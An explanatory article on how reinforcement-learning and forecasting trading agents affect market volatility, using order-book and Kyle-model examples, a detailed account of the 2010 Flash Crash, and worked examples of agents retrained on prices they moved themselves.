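# Trading Agents That Learn from Reward, and What They Do to Market Volatility

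## How trades move prices and how a trading agent learns

A trading agent is a computer program that sends buy and sell orders to a financial market without a person approving each one. Older agents are scripted, which means they follow rules written by a person and don't change them from experience. Newer agents learn through reinforcement learning, in which designers pick a numerical reward, such as trading profit, and the program tries actions and shifts towards those that earned more reward. Researchers first applied this method to market making, the business of offering both to buy and to sell, in 2001, and most research on that use dates from after 2018, according to a survey by Bai, Gao and colleagues (2024), *A Review of Reinforcement Learning in Financial Applications*.

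An agent that learns from market prices changes those prices when it trades, as do other learning agents. This might make prices swing more widely, make it harder for everyone else to trade in large quantities, or do neither. Trading firms keep their programs private, so most of the direct evidence comes from simulated markets.

### The limit order book

More than half of the world's financial markets match buyers and sellers through a limit order book, as Gould, Porter and colleagues (2010) reported in *Limit order books*. The book is the list of waiting offers to buy and sell an asset, sorted by price. In one of their examples, the highest offer to buy (the bid) is $1.50 and the lowest offer to sell (the ask) is $1.53. The spread is the gap of 3 cents, and the mid price is halfway between the bid and the ask, at $1.515.

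Depth is the quantity waiting at each price. On the buying side of this book, 2 lots wait at $1.50, 1 lot at $1.49 and more at $1.48. Suppose someone wants to sell 4 lots immediately. The exchange matches the first 2 lots at $1.50, the third at $1.49 and the fourth at $1.48. The seller receives $5.97, compared with $6.06 for 4 lots at the mid price. After the sale, the next trader faces a bid of $1.48, a spread of 5 cents and a mid price that is one cent lower.

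The table gives the state of the book after several different orders, each arriving alone at the starting book.

| Arriving order | Bid | Ask | Mid | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.50 | $1.53 | $1.515 | $0.03 |
| Sell 4 lots immediately | $1.48 | $1.53 | $1.505 | $0.05 |
| Buy 3 lots immediately | $1.50 | $1.54 | $1.52 | $0.04 |
| Buy 5 lots immediately | $1.50 | $1.55 | $1.525 | $0.05 |
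| Offer to buy 3 lots at $1.51 | $1.51 | $1.53 | $1.52 | $0.02 |
| Offer to buy 3 lots at $1.48 | $1.50 | $1.53 | $1.515 | $0.03 |

A market order trades immediately, and a limit order waits in the order book. A market order to buy 3 lots and a limit order to buy 3 lots at $1.51 both raise the mid price to $1.52, but the market order widens the spread and the limit order narrows it.

Real books work the same way. *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (Kearns, Kulesza and Nevmyvaka, 2010) gives an example from a snapshot of the book for Microsoft shares, with a bid of $24.062 and an ask of $24.069. An order for 2,000 shares at up to $24.08 buys 1,000 shares at $24.069, 500 at $24.07 and 200 at $24.08. The remaining 300 shares become the new bid at $24.08, and the ask rises to $24.09. The order, worth less than $50,000, moves the mid price by about 2 cents.

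Liquidity is how much one can trade quickly without moving the price much. Kyle (1985) divided it into three parts in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*. Tightness is the cost of buying and promptly selling again, so a narrow spread makes a market tight. Depth is the order size needed to move the price by a given amount. Resiliency is the speed at which the price recovers after a random, uninformative shock. Limit orders supply liquidity and market orders use it up, so Kearns and colleagues argued that only market orders give other traders cause for concern. That holds when a trader places a limit order, but the trader can also cancel it. If the owners of the 2 lots at $1.50 withdraw them, the next seller gets $1.49 although nobody has traded.

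### Price impact

Price impact is how much a trade moves the price. Part of it is mechanical, because the trade uses up the best offers. The rest would remain even if the order book refilled immediately, because a large buyer may know something that other traders do not.

Kyle built the standard model of this second part. An informed speculator knows what the asset will turn out to be worth. Noise traders buy and sell at random. Market makers set the price and see only the sum of everybody's orders, with purchases counted as positive and sales as negative. This sum is the net order flow. Since the market makers cannot tell informed buying from random buying, they raise the price somewhat for any net buying:

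price change = λ × net order flow

Here λ (lambda) is the price impact of one share. The model fixes its size. Write p₀ for the opening price, v for the true value, σv for the standard deviation of that value around p₀, and σu for the standard deviation of the noise traders' net order. A speculator who buys x shares earns (v − p₀ − λx) × x on average, and earns most by choosing x = (v − p₀) / 2λ. The market makers expect this, and set the price at the best estimate of v that the order flow allows. Only one value of λ fits both sides:

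λ = σv / (2σu)

Suppose the asset opens at $50, σv is $2 and σu is 10,000 shares. Then λ is $0.0001 per share, so a net order of 10,000 shares moves the price by $1. If the true value is $53, the speculator buys 15,000 shares. If the noise traders sell 5,000, the net flow is 10,000 shares and the price rises to $51. The speculator makes $2 a share, or $30,000. Had the noise traders sold 20,000 shares instead, the price would have fallen to $49.50, even though the true value was $53.

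Because λ multiplies the net flow, 10,000 shares of buy orders and 10,000 shares of sell orders together leave the price unchanged. *Liquidity Premium and Investment Horizons* (2026) concludes that signed volume should therefore predict short-run returns better than total volume.

The rule simplifies by making impact permanent and proportional to trade size, whereas the Microsoft order book might well refill within seconds. *Price Impact* (2009) justifies proportionality with earlier theoretical work showing that, if impact is permanent, any other relationship between size and impact would allow price manipulation. For instance, if large orders moved the price less per share than small ones, a trader could push the price up with many small purchases and then sell everything in one block at a profit.

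### Volatility, with and without news

Volatility is the size of price fluctuations, usually measured as the standard deviation of returns, where a return is the percentage change in price from one period to the next. For example, a calm asset might have daily returns of +1%, −1%, +1% and −1%, and a rough one +4%, −2%, +2% and −4%. Both average zero, so the standard deviation is the square root of the average squared return, which is 1% for the calm asset and √((16 + 4 + 4 + 16) / 4) = √10, or about 3.2%, for the rough one. Despite this difference, $100 invested in either asset would end within 20 cents of its starting value.

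Measured volatility also depends on which price is used. If trades in the small book above alternate between buyers paying $1.53 and sellers accepting $1.50, trade prices show returns of about 2% in either direction while the mid price stays the same. A study of volatility therefore has to state which price it used and how often it sampled.

Prices ought to move when news about value arrives, so volatility by itself is no defect. In the worked example the speculator's information is the only news, and it gives the price a standard deviation of $1.41. That is less than the $2 for the value itself, because only half of the speculator's information gets into the price. Doubling the amount of noise trading leaves this figure unchanged. The market makers, knowing that more of the flow is noise, halve λ. (Kyle noted that this result depends on a speculator who is indifferent to risk.)

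Suppose that noise trading doubles but the market makers fail to notice and keep λ at $0.0001. The standard deviation of net order flow rises to about 22,400 shares and that of the price to $2.24, which is more than the standard deviation of the value. A sensible estimate of a quantity cannot vary more than the quantity itself, so some of this movement must be excess volatility, which is movement beyond what news about value justifies. It arises here because the market makers kept using a rule that had fitted an earlier market, and a learned agent can easily make the same mistake.

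Outside a model, separating the two is hard because nobody observes the true value. An impact formula does not help, because a price that moves with order flow looks the same whether or not the orders carried information. *How markets slowly digest changes in supply and demand* (2008) makes this point about Kyle's rule, which fits private information and random swings in supply and demand equally well. In a simulation, the experimenter sets the true value and can compare the price with it.

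### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning describes trading in terms of states, actions and rewards. The state is what the agent observes before it acts, including recent prices, the spread, the balance of buy and sell orders in the book, and its own holdings. The action is what it does, such as buying 100 shares or posting a bid at a certain price. The reward is the number it receives afterwards. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the largest total reward over time.

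*Reinforcement Learning in Economics and Finance* (Charpentier, Élie and Remlinger, 2020) emphasises that an action changes future states as well as the present reward. A trader who buys 10,000 shares has to sell them later, at a price that the purchase has already moved. In ordinary statistical forecasting, past guesses normally do not change the next observation.

Q-learning is one of the simplest methods. The agent keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each state s and action a. The number is its running estimate of the total reward that will follow from taking that action in that state. After each action the agent sees a reward r and a new state s′, and corrects one cell of the table:

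new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + ρ × best Q in s′]

The bracket estimates the action's value from the latest experience, by adding the reward just received to the highest value the agent currently expects from its new state. The learning rate α sets how much weight this estimate has relative to all earlier experience. The discount factor ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts relative to immediate reward.

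Suppose an agent is in the state "the price just fell", and its table gives $2.00 for buying and $2.50 for holding. It buys anyway, for a reason explained below, and earns $5. The next state is "the price just rose", where its highest estimate is $4.00, for selling. With ρ = 0.95, the bracket comes to 5 + 0.95 × 4 = $8.80. If the agent learns fast, with α = 0.1, its new estimate for buying is 0.9 × 2.00 + 0.1 × 8.80 = $2.68. That is more than the $2.50 for holding, so after one profitable trade the agent will buy the next time the price falls. If it learns slowly, with α = 0.01, the new estimate is only $2.07 and it will keep holding.

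The agent bought against its own table because it sometimes has to explore. With a probability called the exploration rate, it picks an action at random, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimate. Without exploration, it would never discover that a neglected action earns a high reward. Designers usually start the rate high and lower it over time.

The simulated speculators in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) use a learning rate of 0.01, a discount factor of 0.95 and an exploration rate that starts at 100% and takes about 1.4 million rounds to halve. Each speculator observes the last price, the last value and the current value, on grids of 31, 10 and 10 points, and chooses among 15 order sizes, which makes 46,500 cells to fill in. The speculators aren't given Kyle's formula or any other description of how the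 price responds to orders, so they can learn about price impact only by filling in those cells.

Q-learning provably finds the best policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the environment keeps working the same way. A market with many other learners breaks the second condition, a problem known as non-stationarity.

A table of estimates also becomes impractical once the state includes a whole order book. Larger systems replace it with a neural network, or skip the estimates and adjust the policy directly. For example, the market maker in *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Cheridito and Weiss, 2026) learns to spread orders of varying sizes over several price levels at once.

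### What the reward pays for

The simplest reward is profit, which is the change in the agent's cash plus the change in the market value of its holdings. The drawback for a market maker is that the agent can do well for a long time by holding a large position in a rising asset, which is a bet on the price and has little to do with supplying liquidity.

Designers therefore often subtract an inventory penalty from the reward. Suppose a market maker earns $30 in an hour and the penalty is $0.0001 times the square of the number of shares it has left. If it ends the hour with 100 shares, the penalty is $1 and the reward is $29. If it ends with 500 shares, the penalty is $25 and the reward is $5. Because the penalty grows faster than the position, the agent learns to get rid of large positions. Whether it does so gradually or by dumping shares on the market depends on the rest of its training.

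Agents that execute a large order for someone else are instead rewarded for keeping the cost of execution low relative to a benchmark price. The seller of 4 lots above received $5.97 against a benchmark of $6.06, a shortfall of 9 cents, or about 1.5%. An agent with this reward learns to split orders and wait for the order book to refill. Portfolio managers often use return divided by its volatility as the reward, and the Sharpe ratio is the best-known version of this measure.

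Nearly all of these rewards concern the agent's own money. Even a volatility penalty usually applies to the volatility of the agent's wealth. The survey by Bai and colleagues notes an exception in Chan and Shelton's 2001 work, which brought reinforcement learning to market making. Their reward included market quality, through measures such as the spread. An agent without such a term has no reason to keep prices steady, except where unsteady prices reduce its reward.

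### Scripted and learned agents

A scripted market maker might follow the rule "if holdings exceed 500 shares, lower both quotes by one cent". A person chose both numbers. Anyone with access to the code can work out what the program will do with 501 shares, and it will do the same tomorrow. Several such programs together may still produce something that none of their programmers foresaw, even though each program is predictable on its own.

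A learned agent might end up behaving in exactly this way without anyone having chosen that behaviour. Its designers chose the state, the actions, the reward, the learning rate and the market it trained in, and the behaviour came out of the training. Its code contains a short, readable update formula and either a table of 46,500 numbers or the weights of a neural network. A reader can look up the action for any state in the table, but not why training favoured that action. With a network, the practical approach is to feed it situations and watch what it does. Bai and colleagues list explainability among the main obstacles to wider use of reinforcement learning in finance.

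Developers can freeze an agent when they deploy it, which keeps it as constant as a script until they retrain it. They can also let it keep updating, in which case its behaviour may change from day to day without anyone modifying it. Agents that run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, don't fit neatly into either group. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, describes some systems that change course using notes they keep on past trades, with no further training, and others that rewrite their own strategy code.

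### The loop

Most learned trading agents train on historical data, where their orders cannot move the price as they can in a live market. Ma and Huang (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Finance*, treat this mismatch as one of the main difficulties of the field. Suppose the price rose from $50.00 to $50.80 in the historical data. An agent training on this data finds that buying 20,000 shares earned $16,000 and that buying 200,000 would have earned ten times as much, so it learns to place the largest orders it can. In a live market with a λ of $0.0001 per share, the order for 20,000 shares pushes the price it pays to $52.00. If the asset is then worth $50.80, the agent has lost $24,000. The best order would have been 4,000 shares, for a profit of $1,600.

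One common remedy is to train the agent in a simulated order book that reacts to its orders. Jain, Firoozye and colleagues (2024), who reviewed such simulators in *Limit Order Book Simulations*, consider this responsiveness essential. They point out a further benefit, since each real security has had only one history and an agent trained on that alone may just memorise it. The other, proposed by Ma and Huang, keeps the historical data but trains the agent against the worst price response within a plausible range. The range is skewed so that a purchase tends to push the price up. In their tests this gave better risk-adjusted returns. This training protects the agent from its own price impact, but does not necessarily protect the market.

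The agent's trades move the price, the resulting prices become training data for this agent or the next one, and the training changes the trades. Whether this feedback loop lowers or raises volatility depends on how the agents have learned to respond to price changes. Suppose that news lifts the price by $1 and that the agents have learned to buy 5,000 shares for every dollar of increase. With the same λ, their buying adds 50 cents, which leads them to buy 2,500 more shares and adds another 25 cents, and so on until the price has risen by $2. If they have instead learned to sell 5,000 shares for every dollar of increase, the price settles only 67 cents up. This reduces volatility, but if the news was worth a dollar, it also leaves the price 33 cents too low. If they buy 10,000 shares per dollar, each round of buying is as large as the one before, and under this simple rule the price never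 settles.

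## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, a crash among scripted programs

Scripted agents can also produce a feedback loop like the one just described, as long as they respond to the market. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. According to *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016), no news about the economy or the companies can explain the fall and recovery.

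The official account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Staff of the CFTC, which regulates US futures markets, and the SEC, which regulates the stock market, released it on 30 September 2010. The other main source is *The Flash Crash*, a study by Kirilenko, Kyle (who developed the price impact model) and colleagues. It uses confidential records of every trade by every account in the market where the crash began.

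That market was the E-mini, a futures contract worth $50 times the S&P 500 index of large US shares, or about $55,000 that day. Investors use it to bet on the whole stock market or insure against a fall, and its price usually moves slightly before share prices do. It trades in a single limit order book at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). The smallest price step, called a tick, is a quarter of an index point, or $12.50 per contract.

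### From the first sale to the recovery

Bad economic and political news from Europe had pushed prices down all day. Volatility was high, and the order book was thinning. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute. The company set no price floor and no minimum time for the sale.

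The same company had made a sale at least this large once in the previous year. That time, it placed some of the orders by hand, used programs that took account of price and time as well as volume, and took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On 6 May the program sold all 75,000 in about 20 minutes.

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very often and hold positions only briefly, were among the first buyers. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 such accounts among more than 15,000. By 2:41 these fast traders held about 3,300 more contracts than they had sold. In the next three minutes they sold about 2,000 of them, while trading nearly 140,000 contracts overall. Then, with few other buyers, they began to buy from and resell to one another. The regulators' staff found that fast traders bought or sold about 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but ended up with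 only about 200 more than before.

The price fell by 3% between 2:41 and 2:44, and by another 1.7% in 15 seconds at 2:45. By 2:45:28, waiting buy orders totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the morning's level. At that moment, an automatic safeguard at the CME stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then climbed, and by 3:08 it was back near its level before the drop.

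Some individual shares fared much worse, mostly after the futures price had turned. Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 at 2:50. The one-cent price came from a stub quote, a placeholder offer that a trader posts far from the market price and does not expect anyone to accept. Once the real offers had gone, orders for immediate sale were matched with the placeholders. Between 2:40 and 3:00 investors made more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

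### The volume loop

The economist Donald Marron described the mechanism in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), published the day after the official account. The program's first sales raised trading volume, and higher volume made the program sell faster. The 9% rule in effect used volume to measure how much selling the market could absorb. Volume is a poor measure of that when traders pass the same contracts back and forth, because each resale adds to volume without adding a buyer who wants to keep the contract.

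A little arithmetic gives an idea of how strong the loop could be. Let V be the number of contracts that others would trade each minute if the program did nothing, and let k be the number of trades that follow from each contract the program sells, counting its own sale. Then:

next minute's sale = 9% × (V + k × this minute's sale)

Suppose V is 30,000, so the program starts by selling 2,700 contracts a minute. If whoever buys a contract keeps it, k is 1 and sales settle at about 2,970 a minute, so the program's response to its own trades has little effect. If each contract changes hands six times, sales settle at about 5,870 a minute, more than double the starting rate. If each changes hands twelve times, sales keep growing. They settle only when each contract changes hands fewer than 1 / 0.09, or about 11, times.

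The published figures don't give the true value of k, though in those 14 seconds fast traders handled 135 contracts for each one they kept. The speed of the sale shows how far volume had risen. The market had averaged about 5,900 contracts a minute over the three previous days, and at that pace a program selling 9% of volume would have taken about two hours and twenty minutes to sell 75,000 contracts. For it to finish in 20 minutes, the market had to trade more than 40,000 contracts a minute. Part of the increase came from other traders reacting to the falling market, and the program responded to their volume in the same way as to the volume it had caused itself.

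### Was it the large seller?

The official account did not name the company, but the press widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas (CNNMoney, 2010). In a statement carried by FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, the company said that its trades made up about 1% of the day's volume and that the market normally absorbs such trades easily.

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, defended the company more specifically. In the steepest part of the fall, the three and a half minutes before 2:45:28, the company accounted for less than 5% of sales. It also did more than half of its selling while the price was rising.

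The 5% figure is a weaker objection than it seems. The program took 9% of the previous minute's volume, so a low share of current trading is to be expected in those minutes, when volume was growing quickly. If volume doubled from one minute to the next, the program's share would be only 4.5%.

The program followed the same rule throughout, but the price fell while it sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and rose while it sold the other 40,000 afterwards. The selling therefore cannot have caused the fall by itself, and something on the buying side must also have differed.

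Account-level data nonetheless indicate that the seller played a large part. Kirilenko and colleagues identified the accounts that mostly bought or mostly sold over the day, which are likely to belong to institutions investing for longer than a few minutes. While the price fell, the sellers in this group sold about 34,000 contracts more than the buyers bought, almost exactly the number the program sold over the same minutes. Intermediaries could not hold that many. The fast traders' combined position never exceeded about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days studied, and the slower market makers' never exceeded 1,500.

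Most of the difference went to traders who bought the cheap futures and probably sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. Aldrich and colleagues studied the full order book to the millisecond and also found that the sale and the unsettled market together were enough to explain the crash. In their simulation, a large sell order can cause such a crash without news, and the chance of another crash depends on the number of fast, liquidity-consuming traders per slower investor.

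### Was it the fast traders?

In a 2011 draft, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues concluded that fast traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse by the way they responded to the selling. In the published version, they emphasized instead that fast traders behaved during the fall much as they had on the days before.

In second-by-second data from outside the crash, the fast traders as a group sold about 31 contracts on average in the same second that the price fell by one tick. During the fall they sold about 33, a difference well within chance. Slower market makers normally bought about 15 contracts in the second when the price fell by a tick. During the fall they bought about one in that second, and the rest of their buying came some seconds later. The fast traders' pattern changed in the recovery after the pause, when they sold about nine contracts in the same second that the price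 rose by a tick, instead of buying about 31 as they normally did. These are correlations, since trades move prices and prices also prompt trades, and the study draws no causal conclusion from them.

The two versions are compatible. Selling when the price falls does little harm while plenty of buy orders are waiting, but can do a lot when almost none are left. The fast traders' sale of 2,000 contracts, which would hardly have mattered that morning, coincided with a further sharp drop. This difference is also the best evidence that the crash did not require learning. The seller's rule was fixed. Outsiders have not seen the fast traders' code, and some of it may well have adapted over weeks or months, but there is little sign in the data that these programs changed their response to prices during the fall, even though the market around them had changed.

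### Was it spoofing?

In April 2015 the CFTC accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from London, of helping to cause the crash by spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. According to the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015), Sarao used a program that placed four to six very large sell orders, each one tick apart, at least three or four price levels above the best ask. The program moved the orders with the price, so other traders could see them but were unlikely ever to buy from them. According to the complaint, it cancelled more than 99% of these orders, which at times made up as much as 40% of all the sell orders in the book.

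Such orders should matter only if traders react to them, and the CFTC's case depends on the many traders and programs that sell when sell orders in the book outweigh buy orders. The CFTC stated that the price typically rebounded when Sarao switched the program off. On 6 May the program ran for more than two hours leading up to the sharp drop, with orders for about 3,600 contracts, worth close to $200 million.

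Aldrich and colleagues confirmed that sell orders piled up far from the best price in the hour before the crash, as one would expect from Sarao's method. But when they tested whether imbalances that deep in the book predict price changes, using data from a variety of days, they found almost no relationship. They concluded that Sarao's orders very probably did not cause the crash, though they could not rule out that some programs were watching the deep levels and left the market because of what they found there.

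The CFTC's own allegation that Sarao used the program on more than 400 trading days between 2010 and 2015 also weakens the charge, because the Flash Crash happened on only one of them.

Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud in November 2016, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. In a settlement that the CFTC (2016) proposed that month, he also admitted the allegations in its complaint. The court ordered him to pay about $38.6 million in all and banned him from trading for life, and in January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. Bloomberg News' *Trader Blamed for 2010 Flash Crash Gets No Jail for Spoofing* (2020) said the trades "may have contributed" to the crash. The plea is good evidence of what Sarao did and intended, but much weaker evidence of what his orders caused, since he could not know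 why other people's programs sold.

Of the three explanations, the large sale into a thin market has the most support, because the size of the sale matches the gap between selling and buying. The fast traders' reselling probably made the fall quicker and deeper. The case for Sarao's spoofing as a cause is the weakest, but spoofing and the large sale could both have played a part, and nobody can test what would have happened without one of them.

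### The five-second pause

The CME calls its safeguard Stop Logic. Many investors leave stop-loss orders with an exchange, instructing it to sell if the price drops to a certain level. When there are few buy orders, one such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next, and so on. The exchange's computer checks whether a chain of these orders would carry the price beyond a set range, which for the E-mini was 6 index points either way. If so, it stops matching orders for five seconds, during which traders can still place, change and cancel orders. The market then reopens with an auction, as it does at the start of each day.

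The auction gives buyers a chance to enter before the next sale. CME Group credited the pause with bringing back liquidity and starting the recovery. Spreads soon returned to normal, but depth stayed much lower than before, according to CFTC staff cited by FIA, a futures industry association.

Aldrich and colleagues were less sure that the pause caused the recovery. They noticed that public reports of trades in SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, had been increasingly delayed since about the time the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label these trades as late, and the recovery started almost at once. They suggested that traders may have withdrawn because they could not trust their data, and returned when the labels cleared up the confusion. The labels appeared shortly after the pause, so timing alone cannot separate the two explanations, and they called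 theirs preliminary.

The stock market also had a safeguard, but it seems to have helped less. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a share when its price moved too fast, and did so for Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture within about five minutes of the low in the futures market. CME Group recounts that these shares kept falling because orders went to other venues, where there may have been fewer buyers. All E-mini trading happens on the CME, so sellers could not go elsewhere when it paused trading for five seconds. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a committee advising both regulators judged in 2011 that the pause had worked well, but warned that five seconds could be too short after a major piece of real news.

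### What a learned agent could change

A learned agent in the seller's place could have dropped the volume rule, since selling into a collapsing market is expensive. At 5% below the starting price, every 1,000 contracts bring in about $2.7 million less. Whether the agent would learn from this loss depends on the benchmark price used in its reward. If the benchmark is the price when the sale began, the loss counts in full. If it is the average market price during the sale, as is common, the agent's own selling lowers the benchmark, and the agent may score well even if it contributes to a crash.

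A Q-learning agent's response to a crash also depends on its learning rate. With a high rate, one expensive crash could teach it to avoid fast selling, while with a low rate it might not change its behavior. Even with a high rate, it could return to fast selling if it still tried it occasionally, because a long calm period would raise its estimate of fast selling's value.

Learning could also make things worse on the buying side. A market maker in the E-mini that earns a spread of one tick makes $12.50 on each contract it buys and promptly resells. If it holds the contract through a fall of 6 index points, it loses $300, as much as it earns on 24 such trades. An agent that learns from profit therefore has a clear incentive to cancel its buy orders as soon as prices start to fall quickly, and the E-mini had no rule obliging anyone to keep offering to buy. People and scripts can also withdraw,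 and the regulators' staff found fewer market makers active during parts of the crash. A learned agent could discover the same tactic without anyone programming it, and the later experiments on learned quoting address whether it does. If many market makers learned to leave at the first sign of trouble, the order book would empty sooner than it did on 6 May, and a smaller sale would start a crash.

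## A forecasting model that retrains on prices it has moved

The selling program in the Flash Crash reacted to trading volume it had helped create, but it followed the same rule all afternoon. A learned agent's rule can itself change when its developers retrain it on prices that its trades have moved.

An agent much simpler than a reinforcement learner is enough to show how this works. It forecasts tomorrow's return from today's, trades on the forecast, and periodically re-estimates its forecasting rule from recent data.

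### An illustration

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that each day's return depends on the return the day before, on the agent's order and on chance:

next return = a × last return + λ × order + noise

The coefficient a describes a pattern the market has without the agent. With a = 0.1, a 1% rise today is followed on average by a 0.1% rise tomorrow. λ is the price impact from Kyle's model, expressed here as a percentage change per share. If 10,000 shares move a $50 price by $1, or 2%, then λ is 0.0002% per share.

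The agent's estimate of the coefficient is f, so its forecast is f times the last return. It buys k shares for each percentage point of return it forecasts, and sells if the forecast is negative. Putting this order into the equation gives:

next return = (a + λkf) × last return + noise

The product c = λk measures how much of its own forecast the agent brings about by trading. With k = 2,500 shares, c is 0.5. A forecast of a 0.1% rise then leads the agent to buy 250 shares, which pushes the price up by 0.05%.

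The developers first fit the agent to data from before it traded and find f = 0.1. Once it trades, the market's coefficient becomes 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. When they retrain on the new data they find 0.15, and the agent's orders grow by half, which raises the coefficient again. Each retraining follows the same rule:

new f = a + c × old f

The estimates run 0.1, 0.15, 0.175, 0.1875 and so on, approaching the value at which the new f equals the old one. That value is f = a / (1 − c), or 0.2 in this case.

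The coefficient f determines V, the variance of returns (the square of their volatility). Today's variance equals f² × V, carried over from yesterday, plus the variance of the noise, so V is the noise variance times 1 / (1 − f²). The table compares an agent frozen after its first training with one that developers retrain repeatedly, using a noise variance of 1.

| c | Coefficient, frozen agent | Variance, frozen agent | Coefficient, retrained agent | Variance, retrained agent |
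|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.05 | 1.003 | 0.067 | 1.004 |
| 0 (no impact) | 0.10 | 1.010 | 0.10 | 1.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 1.023 | 0.20 | 1.042 |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 1.033 | 0.50 | 1.333 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 1.037 | 1.00 | no finite limit |

The frozen agent barely affects volatility at any of these values of c. Retraining raises it a lot, but only when c is large. With retraining, volatility is less than 2% above that of a market without the agent at c = 0.5, and about 15% above at c = 0.8. At c = 0.9 the estimate reaches 0.69 after ten retrainings and 0.89 after twenty, rising slowly towards 1, the value at which every return carries over in full into the next.

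Daily variance also understates how much the price moves over longer periods. A surprise that lifts the price by 1% today leads to further rises of f%, f²% and so on, for a total rise of 1 / (1 − f) percent. The total is 1.11% without the agent and 2% with the retrained agent at c = 0.8.

With c = −0.5, the agent sells when it forecasts a rise, as a market maker does when it fills other people's buy orders. Its selling weakens the pattern, and variance falls slightly. But selling after a rise doesn't always steady the market. If the original pattern is a reversal, with a = −0.1, an agent with c = 0.5 forecasts a fall after each rise and sells. Its trades strengthen the reversal, so the coefficient settles at −0.2 and the variance is again 1.042.

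### Profit that disappears on exit

Suppose the price has just risen by 1% to $50, c is 0.5, and an order fills at the price it produces, as in Kyle's model. The first version of the agent, with f = 0.1, buys 250 shares at $50.025. The market's own pattern then adds 5 cents, taking the price to $50.075. The agent's sale pushes the price back down by 2.5 cents, so it receives $50.05 a share and earns $6.25 in total. No other order size would have earned more.

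The retrained version, with f = 0.2, buys 500 shares at $50.05. The pattern raises the price to $50.10, the agent's sale lowers it back to $50.05, and the agent earns nothing. Yet it now looks like a better forecaster, because it forecast a rise of 0.2% and the price rose by that much. On 500 shares, that looks like a profit of $50. At c = 0.8, the retrained agent buys 2,000 shares, appears to make $500 and actually loses $300. Its forecasts now explain 25% of the variance in returns, compared with 1% before it started trading.

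So an agent trained to forecast accurately can learn to trade too much. An agent rewarded with the cash left after selling could learn that this loses money, provided it also tried smaller orders. If the reward counts unsold shares at the market price, the loss appears only when the agent sells them.

The equation for the next return leaves out these exits, which matters for the last row of the table. If the agent sells each day what it bought the day before, its sales offset some of its purchases. The coefficient then settles at 0.25 instead of 0.5 when c = 0.8, with a variance of 1.11, and at about 0.28 when c = 0.9. The runaway case therefore requires an agent that keeps adding to its position, or a stream of new money going into the asset.

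*Self-Inflated Funds* (van der Beck, Bouchaud and Villamaina, 2025) uses daily data on exchange-traded funds to separate the returns that funds earned on their holdings from those that their own buying produced. Funds that grew quickly while holding shares that are hard to trade pushed up the prices of what they already owned. Investors put more money into funds in response to both kinds of return, but the inflated funds did worse in the long run. These investors make the same mistake as the retrained agent, because past returns alone don't show how much of the gain came from the fund's own buying.

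### When trading removes the pattern

In the example, the agent's order reaches the market during the same day whose return it has forecast, so the order helps the forecast come true. If the agent instead buys before the close on the day of the first rise, its purchase of 250 shares adds 0.05% to that day's return. If the next day's price then ends up where it would have been anyway, only 0.05% of the expected 0.1% is left. If enough traders do the same, the pattern disappears.

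Schmitt (2026), in *Algometrics*, proved that trading on forecasts can reverse the ranking of two forecasting models. One model predicts a signal's full effect, and a cautious one predicts only a quarter of it. On past data the full model is much more accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.25 against 0.81. In use, the traders who follow a model push the outcome against its forecast. With Schmitt's illustrative feedback strength, the cautious model becomes more accurate once adoption passes 44%, and at full adoption the formulas give errors of 2.07 for the full model and 0.42 for the cautious one. These numbers are stylized. For evidence from real markets, Schmitt cites earlier studies, which found that published patterns in share returns lose much of their predictive power once investors know about them.

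*The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) found a similar decline in a simulation where investors forecast with neural networks of different sizes and their combined orders set the price. As more investors adopted the larger network, the gain from upgrading to it fell by 44%, because the price already reflected much of the information the larger network could extract.

Developers cannot tell from old prices alone whether trading will strengthen or remove a pattern. In the example, data from before the agent traded can be used to estimate a but not λ, and Schmitt's first theorem is a general version of this result. The agent's own trading record helps little, because its order is always an exact multiple of the last return, so a regression cannot separate the effects of the two. Developers could compare the coefficient before and after they deployed the agent, but other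 things in the market may have changed in the meantime.

Schmitt's remedy is to randomize part of the trading. If the agent sometimes buys more or less than its rule calls for, comparing the returns that follow shows how much its trades move the price. Agents that explore, such as Q-learning agents, already produce such data. Schmitt's guarantee holds only over short horizons and when impact is proportional to order size. Randomizing also costs money, because some trades deliberately depart from the agent's rule.

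### Performative prediction

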